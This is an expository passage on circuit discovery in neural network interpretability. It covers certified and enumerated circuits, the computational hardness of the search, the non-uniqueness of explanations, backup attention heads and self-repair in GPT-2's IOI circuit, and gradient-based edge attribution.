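Both versions used the same search procedure, so the gain in robustness came from the test. On MNIST, the stricter test mostly added neurons to a similar circuit. The certified circuits had on average 4.1 neurons that the sampled ones lacked, and were missing only 0.8 of the neurons in the sampled ones.

*Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) shows the effect of the test without any search error, in the related problem of finding the smallest set of inputs a model needs. A digit classifier reads sixteen blocks of an image, each with four possible values. The smallest set of blocks that preserves its predictions has eleven blocks when tested on 510 held-out images and fifteen when tested on all 4.3 billion possible inputs. Both numbers are exact minima, so the difference comes entirely from the wider test.

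A different test can also make circuits smaller. In another experiment, Hadad and colleagues certified MNIST circuits against replacement values from nearby images and got an average of 17.0 neurons, compared with 20.0 when an ordinary search set removed neurons to zero. Zero can be further from a neuron's normal value than any value it takes on a nearby image, so the ordinary search may have had to keep more neurons. The difference in size therefore doesn't show that the certified search was better at finding small circuits.

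One of their traffic-sign examples does reveal a search error. For images of a roundabout sign, the sampled search kept 35 filters and the certified search kept 26. The certified circuit works across a region that includes the original images, so it also passes the easier test on those images alone. The sampled search therefore kept at least nine more filters than necessary. The team picked this case for a visual comparison, so it does not show how often such errors happen.

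The experiment with blocking sets compared three methods under the same test. Binary search was fastest but produced larger circuits. A single greedy pass took longer and produced smaller ones. The hitting-set method was slowest but gradually approached the smallest size.

*BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) describes a method that scored edges using gradients, then chose among them by integer linear programming, an exact optimisation method. It found sets of edges with much higher total scores than greedy selection did, but the circuits were not significantly more faithful. The paper suggests that the scores were inaccurate, in which case a more thorough search only fits their errors more closely.

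"Certified" can also refer to stability. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) present a procedure that works with any search method. It runs the search on many random subsets of the data and keeps the parts that nearly always appear. They prove, with a chosen level of confidence, that the decisions about those parts would stay the same if a limited number of examples were added, deleted or replaced. For example, if each subset omits 90% of the examples on average and a part must appear in more than 95% of the runs, the guarantee covers up to five such changes.

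In tests on GPT-2 small, the certified circuits had up to 80% fewer edges than those from the original search and were at least as accurate. But the guarantee covers only how the result depends on the data. A greedy search of the six XOR nodes would return the same five nodes for any data that covered all four inputs, so the method could certify all five.

### How hard the general problem is

Adolfi and colleagues asked whether any fast method could always find small circuits. They studied multilayer perceptrons, treating single neurons as the parts and setting removed neurons to zero. Even for one input, deciding whether some circuit of a given size reproduces the network's output is NP-complete. A proposed circuit is easy to check, but no method can always find one in time that grows only polynomially with the network's size (such as n² or n³) unless P = NP, which most computer scientists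 believe is false.

The proof, in the paper's *Appendix* (2025), turns a known hard problem into a circuit search. The problem is, for example, to find four people in a group who all know one another. The network has a neuron for each person and a neuron for each pair of acquaintances. A pair neuron is active only if both of its people are in the circuit, and the output needs six active pair neurons. Four people form six pairs, so a working circuit of twelve neurons (four people, six pairs, one input and one output) exists only if four such people do. A fast way to find the smallest circuit would therefore also solve the acquaintance problem quickly.

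This network has only four layers, so the problem is hard even for shallow networks. It becomes harder still if the circuit must work on every possible input. Unless P = NP, polynomial-time methods also cannot guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or within an arbitrarily small percentage of its size. It is not known whether a fast method can always find a subset-minimal circuit of any size. Greedy search finds one in a single pass when the test is monotonic, but each check by a verifier can itself be NP-hard.

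These worst-case results rule out a method that is fast and correct for every network. They do not show that the networks people train are hard cases, or how long a search of one particular network, such as GPT-2 small, must take. Programs often solve large NP-complete problems in practice, and Adolfi and colleagues suggest translating the search for a circuit on a single input into a form that such programs accept. If the lower limits on MNIST are valid, greedy search already found some of the smallest circuits in a trained network.

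Trained networks might be easier to search because they contain redundancy, which gives a search more circuits to find. The *Appendix* notes the drawback that these circuits may be competing explanations of the same behaviour. Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far counts against trained networks being easy to search, because current methods often return circuits that are unfaithful or have unnecessary parts. That evidence is weak, since the methods could be poor enough to fail even if the problem were easy.

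Verification takes so much computation that certified searches are currently limited to small networks. The largest network that Hadad and colleagues searched had 72 filters, and each test on it averaged about 41 seconds. They tried the hitting-set method only on the 34-neuron network. Verifiers can handle some image networks with a million parameters, but transformers remain a major challenge. Even at 41 seconds per test, one greedy pass over GPT-2 small's edges would take about 15 days, and a search for blocking sets of three edges would have about 5.7 trillion groups to check.

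## Enumerating circuits and explanations in a tiny network

In a small enough network, researchers can rule out search errors by testing every candidate. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained small multilayer perceptrons on logic gates such as XOR and enumerated the possible explanations of what the networks had learned. They wanted to know whether only one explanation would meet the field's own criteria. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if ideal data would fix its value uniquely, and the paper applies this idea to explanations.

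### Starting from a circuit or from an algorithm

A circuit shows where a computation happens. A full explanation also needs an interpretation, which describes what each part computes. Méloux and colleagues distinguish two strategies for getting both.

In the circuit-first strategy (where-then-what in the paper), researchers find a circuit and then work out what its parts do. Wang and colleagues did this by hand for the IOI task. In the algorithm-first strategy (what-then-where), researchers start with an algorithm that could solve the task and then look for neurons that behave like the algorithm's variables.

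Even XOR has several algorithms. Here are two, for inputs A and B:

- (A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B)
- (A AND NOT B) OR (B AND NOT A)

Both give the right output for all four inputs, but their intermediate steps differ. Checking the network's outputs therefore can't show which one it uses, if either.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

To test a proposed algorithm, researchers need a mapping that assigns each of its variables to one or more neurons. They then check whether changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the matching neurons in the network:

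1. Choose a base input, a source input and one variable.
2. Run the algorithm on the base input, but give the variable the value it has on the source input.
3. Run the network on the base input, but overwrite the matching neurons with their values from the source input.
4. Check whether the two outputs agree.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of these tests in which the outputs agree. Each test is an activation patch whose resulting output is compared with a prediction.

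For example, this network computes XOR with two hidden neurons, and any output above 0.5 counts as 1:

| A | B | h1 = ReLU(A + B) | h2 = ReLU(A + B − 1) | Output = h1 − 2 × h2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher maps the variable u = A OR B to h1, and v = A AND B to h2. Two possible last steps, "u AND NOT v" and "u XOR v", both give the right answer on every input. They differ only when u is 0 and v is 1, which never happens in a normal run.

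An interchange can create that combination. When the base is (0, 0) and the source is (1, 1), swapping v leaves h1 at 0 and changes h2 to 1, so the network outputs −2, which counts as 0. "u AND NOT v" correctly predicts 0, while "u XOR v" predicts 1. Four bases, four sources and two variables give 32 possible tests. "u AND NOT v" passes them all, for an IIA of 1, while "u XOR v" fails two, for an IIA of 0.94.

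A researcher who interpreted this circuit only from normal runs would have no reason to prefer one version over the other. This is one way a single circuit can have several interpretations.

### How many explanations passed

In a network trained on XOR, Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. Each circuit had 535.8 interpretations on average, giving about 45,500 circuit-interpretation pairs.

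The algorithm-first strategy did not give a unique answer either. Across two candidate algorithms, the team found 159 mappings that were perfect (an IIA of 1) and minimal (no unnecessary neurons), so at least one algorithm fitted the network in 80 or more ways.

Widening the hidden layers made the problem much worse. One median count of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and another rose from 8 to 3,700, partly because wider networks have far more possible circuits. A network with two inputs, one output and two hidden layers has 10 edges if each hidden layer has two neurons and 28 if each has four, so the number of possible circuits grows from 1,024 to about 268 million.

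The team also trained single networks on several gates at once, and the explanations were still not unique. One might have expected a single explanation per gate, because a network with more to do has less spare capacity for computing the same gate in more than one way.

Finally, they trained a larger network on MNIST and enumerated circuits in its last layers only, finding 3,209. These circuits take the output of the earlier layers as given, so the count doesn't measure how many circuits the whole network contains.

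### What enumeration rules out, and what it assumes

The search tested every candidate, so testing order, starting point and gradient approximation can't explain why it found so many circuits. A small sample can't explain it either, because XOR has only four possible inputs and all of them can be tested. The remaining explanation is that the circuit is not unique, and a heuristic that returns one circuit for this network returns one of many that pass the same test.

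However, a greedy search that ends at a locally minimal circuit would have fewer than 85 possible results, because it cannot stop at a circuit that still contains an edge that can be removed without harm.

The enumeration was exhaustive only within limits that the team set, and these limits affect the counts:

- *Sparsity.* A cut-off of 0.3 excludes circuits that keep more than 70% of the network. A lower cut-off could only add circuits, and a higher one would remove some.
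- *Permitted gates.* The number of interpretations depends on which logic gates a neuron may stand for. There are 16 possible gates with two inputs, and allowing more of them can only raise the count.
- *Candidate algorithms.* The team drew its algorithms from a set of 56 formulas. A network could also match an algorithm that is not in the set.
- *Mappings.* A single-neuron mapping assigns each variable to one neuron, so it misses any variable that the network spreads across several.

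The exact numbers therefore mean little outside this setup. But all four limits shrink the list of candidates, so relaxing them would not make the explanations unique.

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) show how much the findings depend on which mappings are permitted. They transform a layer's activations with an invertible function, called an alignment map, then look for the algorithm's variables in the result. The simplest map leaves the activations unchanged. With a linear map, they can find variables spread across many neurons, and a non-linear map can itself be a neural network.

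They prove that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs the task, under fairly weak assumptions. One assumption is that each layer preserves all the information about the input. A complicated enough map can then extract the input, compute what the algorithm would do and choose activations that produce the right output, so the map performs the computation that the explanation attributes to the network.

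In addition to the proof, Sutter and colleagues tested a simple IOI algorithm on Pythia models. With non-linear maps, IIA reached 100% even in models with random weights, which cannot do the task. With linear maps, it came close to 100% only in the fully trained model. A high IIA is therefore weak evidence that a model implements the algorithm unless the researcher also limits the map's complexity, and Sutter and colleagues conclude that there is no principled way to choose that limit.

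### Are near-duplicates really rivals?

Many of the 85 circuits could differ only in edges that have no effect. If a perfect circuit leaves out seven edges that make no difference in any combination, adding back any subset of them gives 128 perfect circuits, including the original, all with the same mechanism.

Relabelling can also multiply interpretations. In the two-neuron network above, a researcher could treat a high value of h1 as 1, which makes it an OR gate, or as 0, which makes it a NOR gate. If the researcher changes the last step to match, both versions score an IIA of 1. Two hidden neurons allow four such descriptions and six allow 64, but all the descriptions of a given network describe the same computation.

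*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* offers some support for this objection. It is a follow-up study that also used small networks trained on Boolean tasks. On simpler tasks, the networks collapsed to one causal pathway with a growing number of redundant circuits. A network can therefore have many circuits but only one main pathway.

Counting distinct explanations requires a rule for when two are the same. Sun and Toneva (2026) propose in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that two interpretations are equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. Relabelling would then not increase the count, because a network that fits the OR version also fits the NOR version.

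They could not test every possible model, so they estimated equivalence by comparing internal representations. They wrote six algorithms for checking whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10, four that sort the numbers and two that count them, and built 100 transformers for each. On a scale from 0 to 1, similarity averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. The measure could therefore distinguish variants of the same approach from different approaches.

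For trained language models, Sun and Toneva's method still depends on an earlier search, because it creates new implementations of an interpretation by altering components outside a known circuit. If that circuit is missing something important, the altered models may no longer share the interpretation.

Evidence conflicts on whether different circuits in larger models are interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in the analysis and tracked how often the resulting claims about a model changed. It found that its circuits were not functionally interchangeable, so the changes can't be dismissed as a choice between circuits that behave identically. Bayat Makou and colleagues varied the prompts and found that their circuits were interchangeable. Researchers therefore have to test for interchangeability in each case, since they can't infer it from the number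 of circuits alone.

### Do the results apply beyond toy networks?

The follow-up study of Boolean networks suggests that a language model could have either more or fewer equivalent circuits than a network that only computes XOR. Wider layers significantly increased the number of equivalent circuits, so a language model might have vastly more. But the simplest tasks produced the most redundancy, and language models do much harder tasks, so they might have fewer.

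*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested pre-trained language models from three families on natural-language questions. For each question, it took a group of neurons that researchers would normally report as responsible for the answer and tested every subset. Alternative subsets that were sufficient to produce the answer were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

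So non-uniqueness also occurs outside toy networks, though its extent varies from one answer to the next. The enumeration covered only the reported group of neurons, which an earlier procedure had to select from the whole model. It could not reveal alternatives that use other neurons, so it may have made the answers look more unique than they are.

### Can sparsity or a stricter test pick a winner?

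Researchers often prefer the simplest explanation that fits, which here would be the smallest circuit. This preference would eliminate circuits with harmless extra edges, but it cannot choose between circuits of the same size. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a later paper from the same research group as the enumeration study, describes a model with two mirror-image pathways. Each provides a minimal explanation, so a preference for sparsity, or any other preference that treats the pathways alike, must rate them equally.

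Training networks to be sparse does not reliably solve the problem either. In the follow-up study on Boolean tasks, methods that encourage sparsity correlated only weakly with uniqueness.

Another option is a more demanding test. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) discusses completeness, which compares the circuit with the full model after removing the same parts from both. If F measures performance, C is the circuit, M is the full model and K is any subset of the circuit, then

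|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small for every K.

In the earlier example with interchangeable heads A and B, a circuit with only A is faithful but incomplete, because if A is removed from both the circuit and the full model, the circuit fails while the model still works through B. The same is true of a circuit with only B. In this case, only the circuit with both heads is complete.

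However, either head can now be removed without harm, so the complete circuit is not minimal in the usual sense. *Evaluating Explanations* notes that faithfulness, completeness and minimality are in tension and that there may be no circuit that satisfies all three. The full test is also impractical because a circuit with 68 edges has about 3 × 10^20 subsets to remove.

*Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a blog post about choosing between circuits in a tiny XOR network, reports a similar pattern. Several circuits tied for the best score when the test patched the circuit itself. Stricter tests, which patched the rest of the network, singled out one set of neurons, but circuits with those neurons and different edges between them still tied.

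Some definitions of an explanation also allow only one to be valid. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) describes such a standard from computational mechanics, a field that studies how systems store and process information. The valid explanation groups together all histories that lead to the same predictions about the future, and there is only one coarsest grouping of this kind.

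This standard may not answer a circuit researcher's question, though. Applied only to XOR's inputs and outputs, it would group (0, 0) with (1, 1) and (0, 1) with (1, 0). That grouping restates what XOR does without explaining how the network's neurons compute it.

### Settling for explanations that work

The pragmatic reply is that explanations don't have to be unique. Méloux and colleagues say researchers can change either the criteria or what they expect of an explanation. If an explanation only has to predict what the network will do and let people control it, several can be acceptable. Uniqueness matters more if the goal is to understand how the network actually works.

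This reply is persuasive only if the explanations make the same predictions in the cases that matter. A circuit with only head A predicts the model's normal output but not the effect of disabling A. Someone who wants to switch off a harmful behaviour therefore needs an explanation that covers both heads.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes this into account and proposes a pragmatic approach in which researchers state in advance which questions an explanation must answer, what form it may take and how they will measure its errors. These choices depend on the purpose, but once researchers have made them, how well an explanation does is objective. If several explanations do equally well, the paper recommends reporting all of them.

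More demanding questions can shrink that set. For example, asking what happens when a researcher disables both heads exposes the flaw in an explanation that mentions only one. If at least one explanation answers every question perfectly, dropping questions can never reduce the number of explanations that answer all the remaining ones perfectly.

The paper also argues that people who believe each network has one true algorithm need to ask such questions just as much, because their evidence must rule out the alternatives. Even useful explanations need controls, since some methods return plausible explanations for networks with random weights. A researcher should therefore check that a method's explanation of the trained network does better than its explanation of a randomised one.

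Researchers can report the whole set of circuits in an XOR network by enumerating them. In GPT-2 small, they can only collect the circuits that repeated searches find, and a search that always makes the same choice will make the set look smaller than it is.

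## Backup components that one-at-a-time tests miss

Most searches test a component by changing it alone and measuring the effect on the output. This works well only if the component's effect doesn't depend on what the others are doing. GPT-2 small, for example, has attention heads that contribute little to the IOI task until other heads are disabled, and then take over their function.

### Three ways for two inputs to combine

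Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe circuits as combinations of three kinds of gate. Suppose heads A and B both feed a component C. In an AND gate, C needs both inputs, and in an OR gate either is enough. In an ADDER gate, each input contributes separately. If A adds 1 and B adds 1.5, C is 2.5 with both, 1.5 without A and 1 without B.

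The table shows which inputs noising and denoising find, and which ones a greedy search then keeps:

| Gate | Noising one input at a time finds | Greedy search with noising keeps | Denoising one input at a time finds | Greedy search with denoising keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | Both | Both | Neither | The one it tests last |
| OR | Neither | The one it tests last | Both | Both |
| ADDER | Both | Both | Both | Both |

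ACDC's result on its OR gate is the noising case in the second row. The denoising case for AND works the same way in reverse. The search repairs A, but the gate's output doesn't change because B is still corrupted, so the search drops A from the circuit and leaves the repaired value in place. Repairing B then restores the output, so the search keeps B.

The difference between the two directions can be expressed as a number. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that

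interaction = effect of noising the component − effect of denoising it

If a working gate outputs 1 and a broken one outputs 0, the interaction for either input is 1 − 0 = 1 in an AND gate and 0 − 1 = −1 in an OR gate. In an ADDER gate, input A has an effect of 1 in both directions, so the interaction is 0. A positive interaction means the rest of the model amplifies the component's effect, and a negative one means the rest of the model can partly replace the component.

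The team measured every head's effect directly in both directions and compared the resulting rankings. For GPT-2 small on the IOI task, the rank correlation (1 means the same order) was 0.92 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names, but only 0.51 when it used unrelated names. For GPT-2 medium with unrelated names, it was 0.15. They also proved that the interaction must be small when the two prompts produce similar values inside the model, so a researcher who uses very similar prompts may see no sign of it.

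Because components interact, their individual effects don't add up to their effect as a group. Switching off all 144 heads in GPT-2 small lowered the logit difference less than switching off only the 26 heads in the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit, which researchers found by hand.

### Searching in both directions

Neither noising nor denoising alone finds both inputs of every gate, so Chen and colleagues run a search with each and compare the circuits. They label an edge AND if only the noising search keeps it, OR if only the denoising search keeps it, and ADDER if both do. The two circuits have to be about the same size. Otherwise the larger one will contain ADDER edges that the smaller one had no room for, and the method will mislabel them.

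A single search can also combine noising and denoising. The combined version of ACDC adds the change in KL divergence from noising an edge to the change from denoising it, and removes the edge only if the sum is below the threshold. An input to an OR gate has almost no effect when noised but a large effect when denoised, so the search keeps it. The combined version of gradient scoring adds the scores from the two directions. For learned masks, the combined version trains one mask in each direction and averages them, because training a single mask on both goals can make the gradients conflict. The combined search takes at most twice as long as the original.

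To check the labels, the team cut one or two edges into the same component of GPT-2 small and measured how much of the gate's effect on the output remained, in KL divergence:

| Edges still connected | AND | OR | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.65 |
| One | 0.02–0.04 | 0.27 | 0.32–0.36 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The pattern fits the definitions well, but this is partly a consistency check, because the team used the same kinds of patching to assign the labels.

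In a more informative test, the team removed each circuit from the full model and measured how well the model still did the IOI task. Removing a circuit that contains every route should do more damage than removing one that misses some. The team compared noising circuits with combined circuits at six sizes, from 100 to 5,000 edges. For EAP, a gradient-based method, removing the combined circuit lowered accuracy by 13 to 23 percentage points more than removing the noising circuit. The difference was 3 to 12 points for Edge Pruning, a learned-mask method, and 2 to 10 points for ACDC. This ordering makes sense because gradient scoring with noising misses both inputs of an OR gate, while the other two methods usually keep one.

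The combined circuits were about as faithful as the noising circuits, except with EAP, where they were clearly better. According to the 2025 preprint of the same paper, this similarity makes it hard to show directly that the combined circuits are superior. Their advantage appears only when someone removes the circuit, for example to stop a model from giving harmful answers. In a small test of this kind, the model's accuracy at reproducing harmful responses fell from 93% to 29% without EAP's circuit, 31% without Edge Pruning's and 13% without the combined one.

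The combined search also made circuits more reproducible. The team ran each search with 30 random seeds and counted the edges on which pairs of circuits differed. For IOI circuits of 1,000 edges, the combined search lowered the average count by about 22 for ACDC and 90 for Edge Pruning. OR gates therefore seem to cause some of the variation between runs. The paper doesn't report the original counts, so we can't tell what share they cause.

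In the IOI circuit, the inputs of an OR gate nearly always came from heads with the same job, while AND gates joined heads with different jobs. This supports the idea that OR gates connect interchangeable routes. But none of the three gates describes XOR or a component that starts working only after another has failed.

### Heads that take over when others fail

Wang and colleagues came across backup components while tracing the IOI circuit back from the output. They used path patching, which changes one head's output while holding the other heads at their normal values, to measure only that head's direct effect. Heads 6 and 9 in layer 9 and head 0 in layer 10 had large positive effects. These name-mover heads attend to the correct name and copy it to the output.

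The team then switched off all three at once. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads were now writing the name, and the team called eight of them backup name movers. Four behave much like the primary name movers, while the other four are more varied. The number eight is somewhat arbitrary because it depends on the team's chosen cut-off, an effect of at least 2%. Part of the recovery also came from the heads that normally lower the right answer's logit. Their effect weakened, and one of them began to raise it.

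Even with the eight backups included, the circuit did not fully pass the completeness test, which removes the same heads from the circuit and the full model and compares the results. The results were mostly similar when the team removed random heads or a whole group, such as the name movers. But when the team searched greedily for the most damaging combination, it found sets of heads whose removal made the results differ by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

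*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) relates backup heads to what philosophers call preemption. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken it anyway. Removing only her throw would therefore show no effect, even though her rock broke the bottle.

Suppose a primary head normally adds 2.0 to the logit difference. A backup adds nothing while the primary works, but would add 1.8 if the primary failed.

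| Change to the normal run | Logit difference | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | – |
| Switch off the primary | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Switch off the backup | 2.0 | 0 |
| Switch off both | 0 | 2.0 |
| Switch off the primary and hold the backup at its normal output | 0 | 2.0 |

One-at-a-time tests make the primary component look minor and its backup look irrelevant. Denoising, which copies a component's clean output into a corrupted run, would find both inputs of an ordinary OR gate. It cannot find this backup, because the backup contributes nothing in the clean run, so copying its output restores nothing.

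### Self-repair beyond the IOI task

Researchers call this compensation self-repair, or the Hydra effect. Wang and colleagues guessed that it came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that other attention layers compensated for a missing one even in language models trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the only cause.

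Backup components usually compensate only partly for the loss of a primary component. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a figure of about 70% from the Hydra study, so removing a primary component would still show about 30% of its original effect. Single-component tests will therefore often detect such a component but underestimate its effect.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for self-repair in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of ordinary text. For each head, they compared the direct contribution they removed with the resulting fall in the logit. If a head contributes 1 and the logit falls by only 0.4, the rest of the model has repaired 0.6. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but it was imperfect.

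Even heads in the last layer showed self-repair, although no attention or MLP layer comes after them to compensate. One likely reason is layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream. Removing one head's output can cause this step to scale up everything else. Some self-repair may therefore involve no backup component for a search to find.

### Testing again after removing the primaries

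If researchers already know the primary heads, they can look for backups by testing every other head twice. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of switching off each head, first in the normal model and then with the primary heads off, and ranks the heads by how much the effect grows. A head that always matters has a large effect both times, so it ranks high only if its effect increases.

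On the IOI task, this ranking separated the eight documented backups from other heads with a score of 0.941, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. EAP-IG, a more accurate version of EAP, scored 0.581. When the team instead removed other sets of three heads, chosen so that the output suffered similar damage, the score fell to about 0.40, so the backups respond to the loss of these particular primaries and not to damage in general.

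The comparison is somewhat biased towards the new method, because Wang and colleagues had also identified the backups by switching off the primaries. But the method's advantage over ordinary scores also has a theoretical basis. Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant head in every measurement of that head in the normal model, including its output, its gradient and the effect of removing it. No scoring formula that uses only those measurements can distinguish the two.

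The method's main weakness is that researchers must supply the primary heads. If they miss those heads in the first search, they will look for backups to the wrong heads in the second.

### Patching sets and pinning witnesses

*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, October 2026) tries to account for interactions without knowing the primaries in advance. It patches several components at once, so that a primary and its backup sometimes fail together. It also pins some later components, which it calls witnesses, at their normal values so that they cannot compensate. These two techniques correspond to the last two rows of the example with a primary and a backup.

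If M is the set of patched components and W is the set of witnesses, the effect under noising is

effect of M = output of the clean run − output with M corrupted and W held at its clean values

Researchers rarely know which components to pin, so the paper averages this effect over many choices of M and W and calls the average the witness-integrated set effect (WISE). Components in neither set recompute their outputs as usual.

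On GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, this reversed the ranking of the two groups:

| Group of heads | Ordinary noising | With witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Primary name movers | 0.14 | 1.16 |
| Backup name movers | 0.74 | 0.60 |

Without witnesses, removing the backups as a group appeared to do about five times as much damage as removing the primaries as a group. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* reports low scores for individual backups, which is compatible with a larger effect when they are all removed together. The backup group's high score also shows that the real backups are at least partly active, unlike the backup in the simplified example.

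### How JuntaLearner ranks the heads

Averaging over enough random sets takes too much computation in a large model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore developed JuntaLearner, which learns which sets are worth testing:

1. Every head starts with the same inclusion score.
2. At each step, the program adds random noise to the scores and selects the k heads with the highest totals. It repeats this to get several sets.
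3. It can also pin a random selection of later heads as witnesses.
4. It patches each set on pairs of prompts and measures how much the behaviour suffers.
5. Gradient descent adjusts the inclusion scores to favour heads whose presence makes the sets more damaging. The selection itself is all-or-nothing, so the program uses a smooth approximation of it to calculate the gradients.
6. The set size k shrinks when the leading heads stop changing, or when the program has used up its steps for that size.

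For GPT-2 small, the set size goes from 20 to 10, 6, 3 and then 1. Large sets can contain both a primary component and its backup, which reveals effects that neither has alone. But a large set's score does not show which members were responsible, so the program needs smaller sets to separate them.

The program ranks heads by the gradients recorded during training rather than by their final inclusion scores, because the optimiser adjusts the step size separately for each head. A head with a small but steady effect can therefore end up with the same inclusion score as one with a large effect. To compute the ranking, the program puts the gradients from every step on the same scale, limits how much any single step can count, and adds them up for each head. Researchers can then take the top 10 or 25 heads as a circuit without running the search again.

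### Results on three models

The team tested JuntaLearner on GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which have 144, 448 and 1,024 attention heads. There were five tasks: IOI, subject–verb agreement, two-digit addition, repeating a sequence of words, and keeping track of which object is in which box. The paper measured faithfulness and two other things:

- *Kill* is the damage from patching the circuit, as a share of the damage from patching every head.

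- *Net* is the kill score minus the average damage that patching the same circuit does to other tasks.

Each score in the table is an average over all fifteen combinations of model and task, and over circuit sizes, with more weight on small circuits. "Signed" rankings put the heads that most help the right answer first, while the others rank heads by the size of their effect, whether it helps or hurts.

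| Method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, tuned for each task and measure | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Single-head patching, signed | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Single-head patching, unsigned | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| EAP-IG, signed | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| EAP-IG, unsigned | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.20 |

JuntaLearner clearly beat EAP-IG, but with one setting per model it scored at most 0.01 higher than signed single-head patching. Taking the sign into account made a much larger difference, improving single-head patching by 0.07 to 0.09. The tuned version of JuntaLearner scored higher, but the team chose its settings using the scores in the table, which gives it an advantage over methods that weren't tuned this way.

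The results also varied by model. On GPT-2 small, JuntaLearner and signed single-head patching were within a few hundredths of each other on nearly every task and measure. On Llama, JuntaLearner beat all the attribution methods on all three measures with the five tasks pooled. On Qwen3, signed EAP-IG matched the best methods on kill for four tasks, but its net score was negative on three. It tended to choose the same heads for different tasks, so removing the circuit for one task also damaged other abilities.

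JuntaLearner's clearest practical advantage is speed on large models. On the slowest Llama task, it took 14 to 16 minutes, compared with 97 minutes for single-head patching. Its running time does not grow with the number of candidate heads, while single-head patching needs a separate run for each one. On the two smaller models, JuntaLearner was two to eight times slower than single-head patching.

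None of the three standard settings uses witnesses, so the results in the table come from testing sets of heads, not from pinning. The team estimated the effect of each option by fitting a statistical model to its training runs. Pinning all the eligible heads lowered all three scores (net, kill and faithfulness) on GPT-2 small and Llama. On Qwen3, it improved net but reduced kill and faithfulness. Starting with large sets and shrinking them improved every score on every model compared with training on single heads, but each estimated gain was smaller than its uncertainty (one standard deviation).

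### Does pinning show how the model normally works?

One argument for holding the backups at their normal values is that it stops the test from changing their behavior. In a normal run, the primary name movers are mainly responsible for writing the answer. Switching them off makes the backups behave differently, so an ordinary test measures a mechanism that it has partly created. Wang and colleagues found the primary name movers with path patching, which also held the other heads at their normal values.

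Pinning also changes what the test measures. In a pinned run, a head has failed but later heads keep the outputs they would have if it were working, a state the model would never reach on its own. The result shows how much the head contributes when nothing can react to its loss. Someone who wants to disable a behaviour needs to know the effect of removing the head while the rest of the model is free to respond. However high the three primary name movers score in pinned runs, switching them off leaves the IOI behaviour almost intact.

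Pinning can also hide part of the normal mechanism. Some heads in the IOI circuit affect the answer only by reducing the name movers' attention to the repeated name. If a researcher pins the name movers, these earlier heads appear to do nothing, even though the model uses them in every normal run. Averaging over random witnesses reduces this problem because some runs leave the name movers free, but the score then depends on how often the procedure pins them.

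Pinning therefore gives better evidence about what a head normally contributes directly to the output, while removing whole groups without pinning better shows how to disable a behaviour. Kill scores measure how well a removal disables the behaviour, since the team lets the rest of the model react when calculating them. So the lower kill scores with pinning on GPT-2 small and Llama are not evidence that pinning misidentifies the normal mechanism.

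*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* argues that researchers should use interactions for diagnosis rather than try to eliminate them. If a head's effect is small in an ordinary test but large when later heads are pinned, the model is probably compensating for the loss of that head. Researchers can then treat the head as a primary, switch it off, and test the others again to find out which ones take over, as Gong and colleagues did.

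## Gradient scores compared with direct tests of each edge

Gradient scoring estimates the effect of each edge instead of testing each one separately. Its basic version is edge attribution patching (EAP). A search with EAP scores the edges and then selects some of them for the circuit, and either stage can go wrong. Researchers who compared gradient scoring with ACDC got very different results, partly because they selected edges in different ways.

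### From a patch to a gradient

Suppose an edge carries the value z in the clean run and z′ in the corrupted run. Let L be a loss that rises as the behaviour gets worse, such as the logit difference multiplied by −1. Patching the edge changes the loss from L(z) to L(z′), and EAP estimates this change as

L(z′) − L(z) ≈ (z′ − z) × slope of L at z

Edge attribution patching (EAP) gives a first-order estimate of how patching an edge changes the loss. It assumes that the loss keeps the slope it has at the clean value all the way to the corrupted value. If patching lowers the edge's value from 2.0 to 1.5 and the slope is −0.6, EAP predicts that the loss will rise by 0.3.

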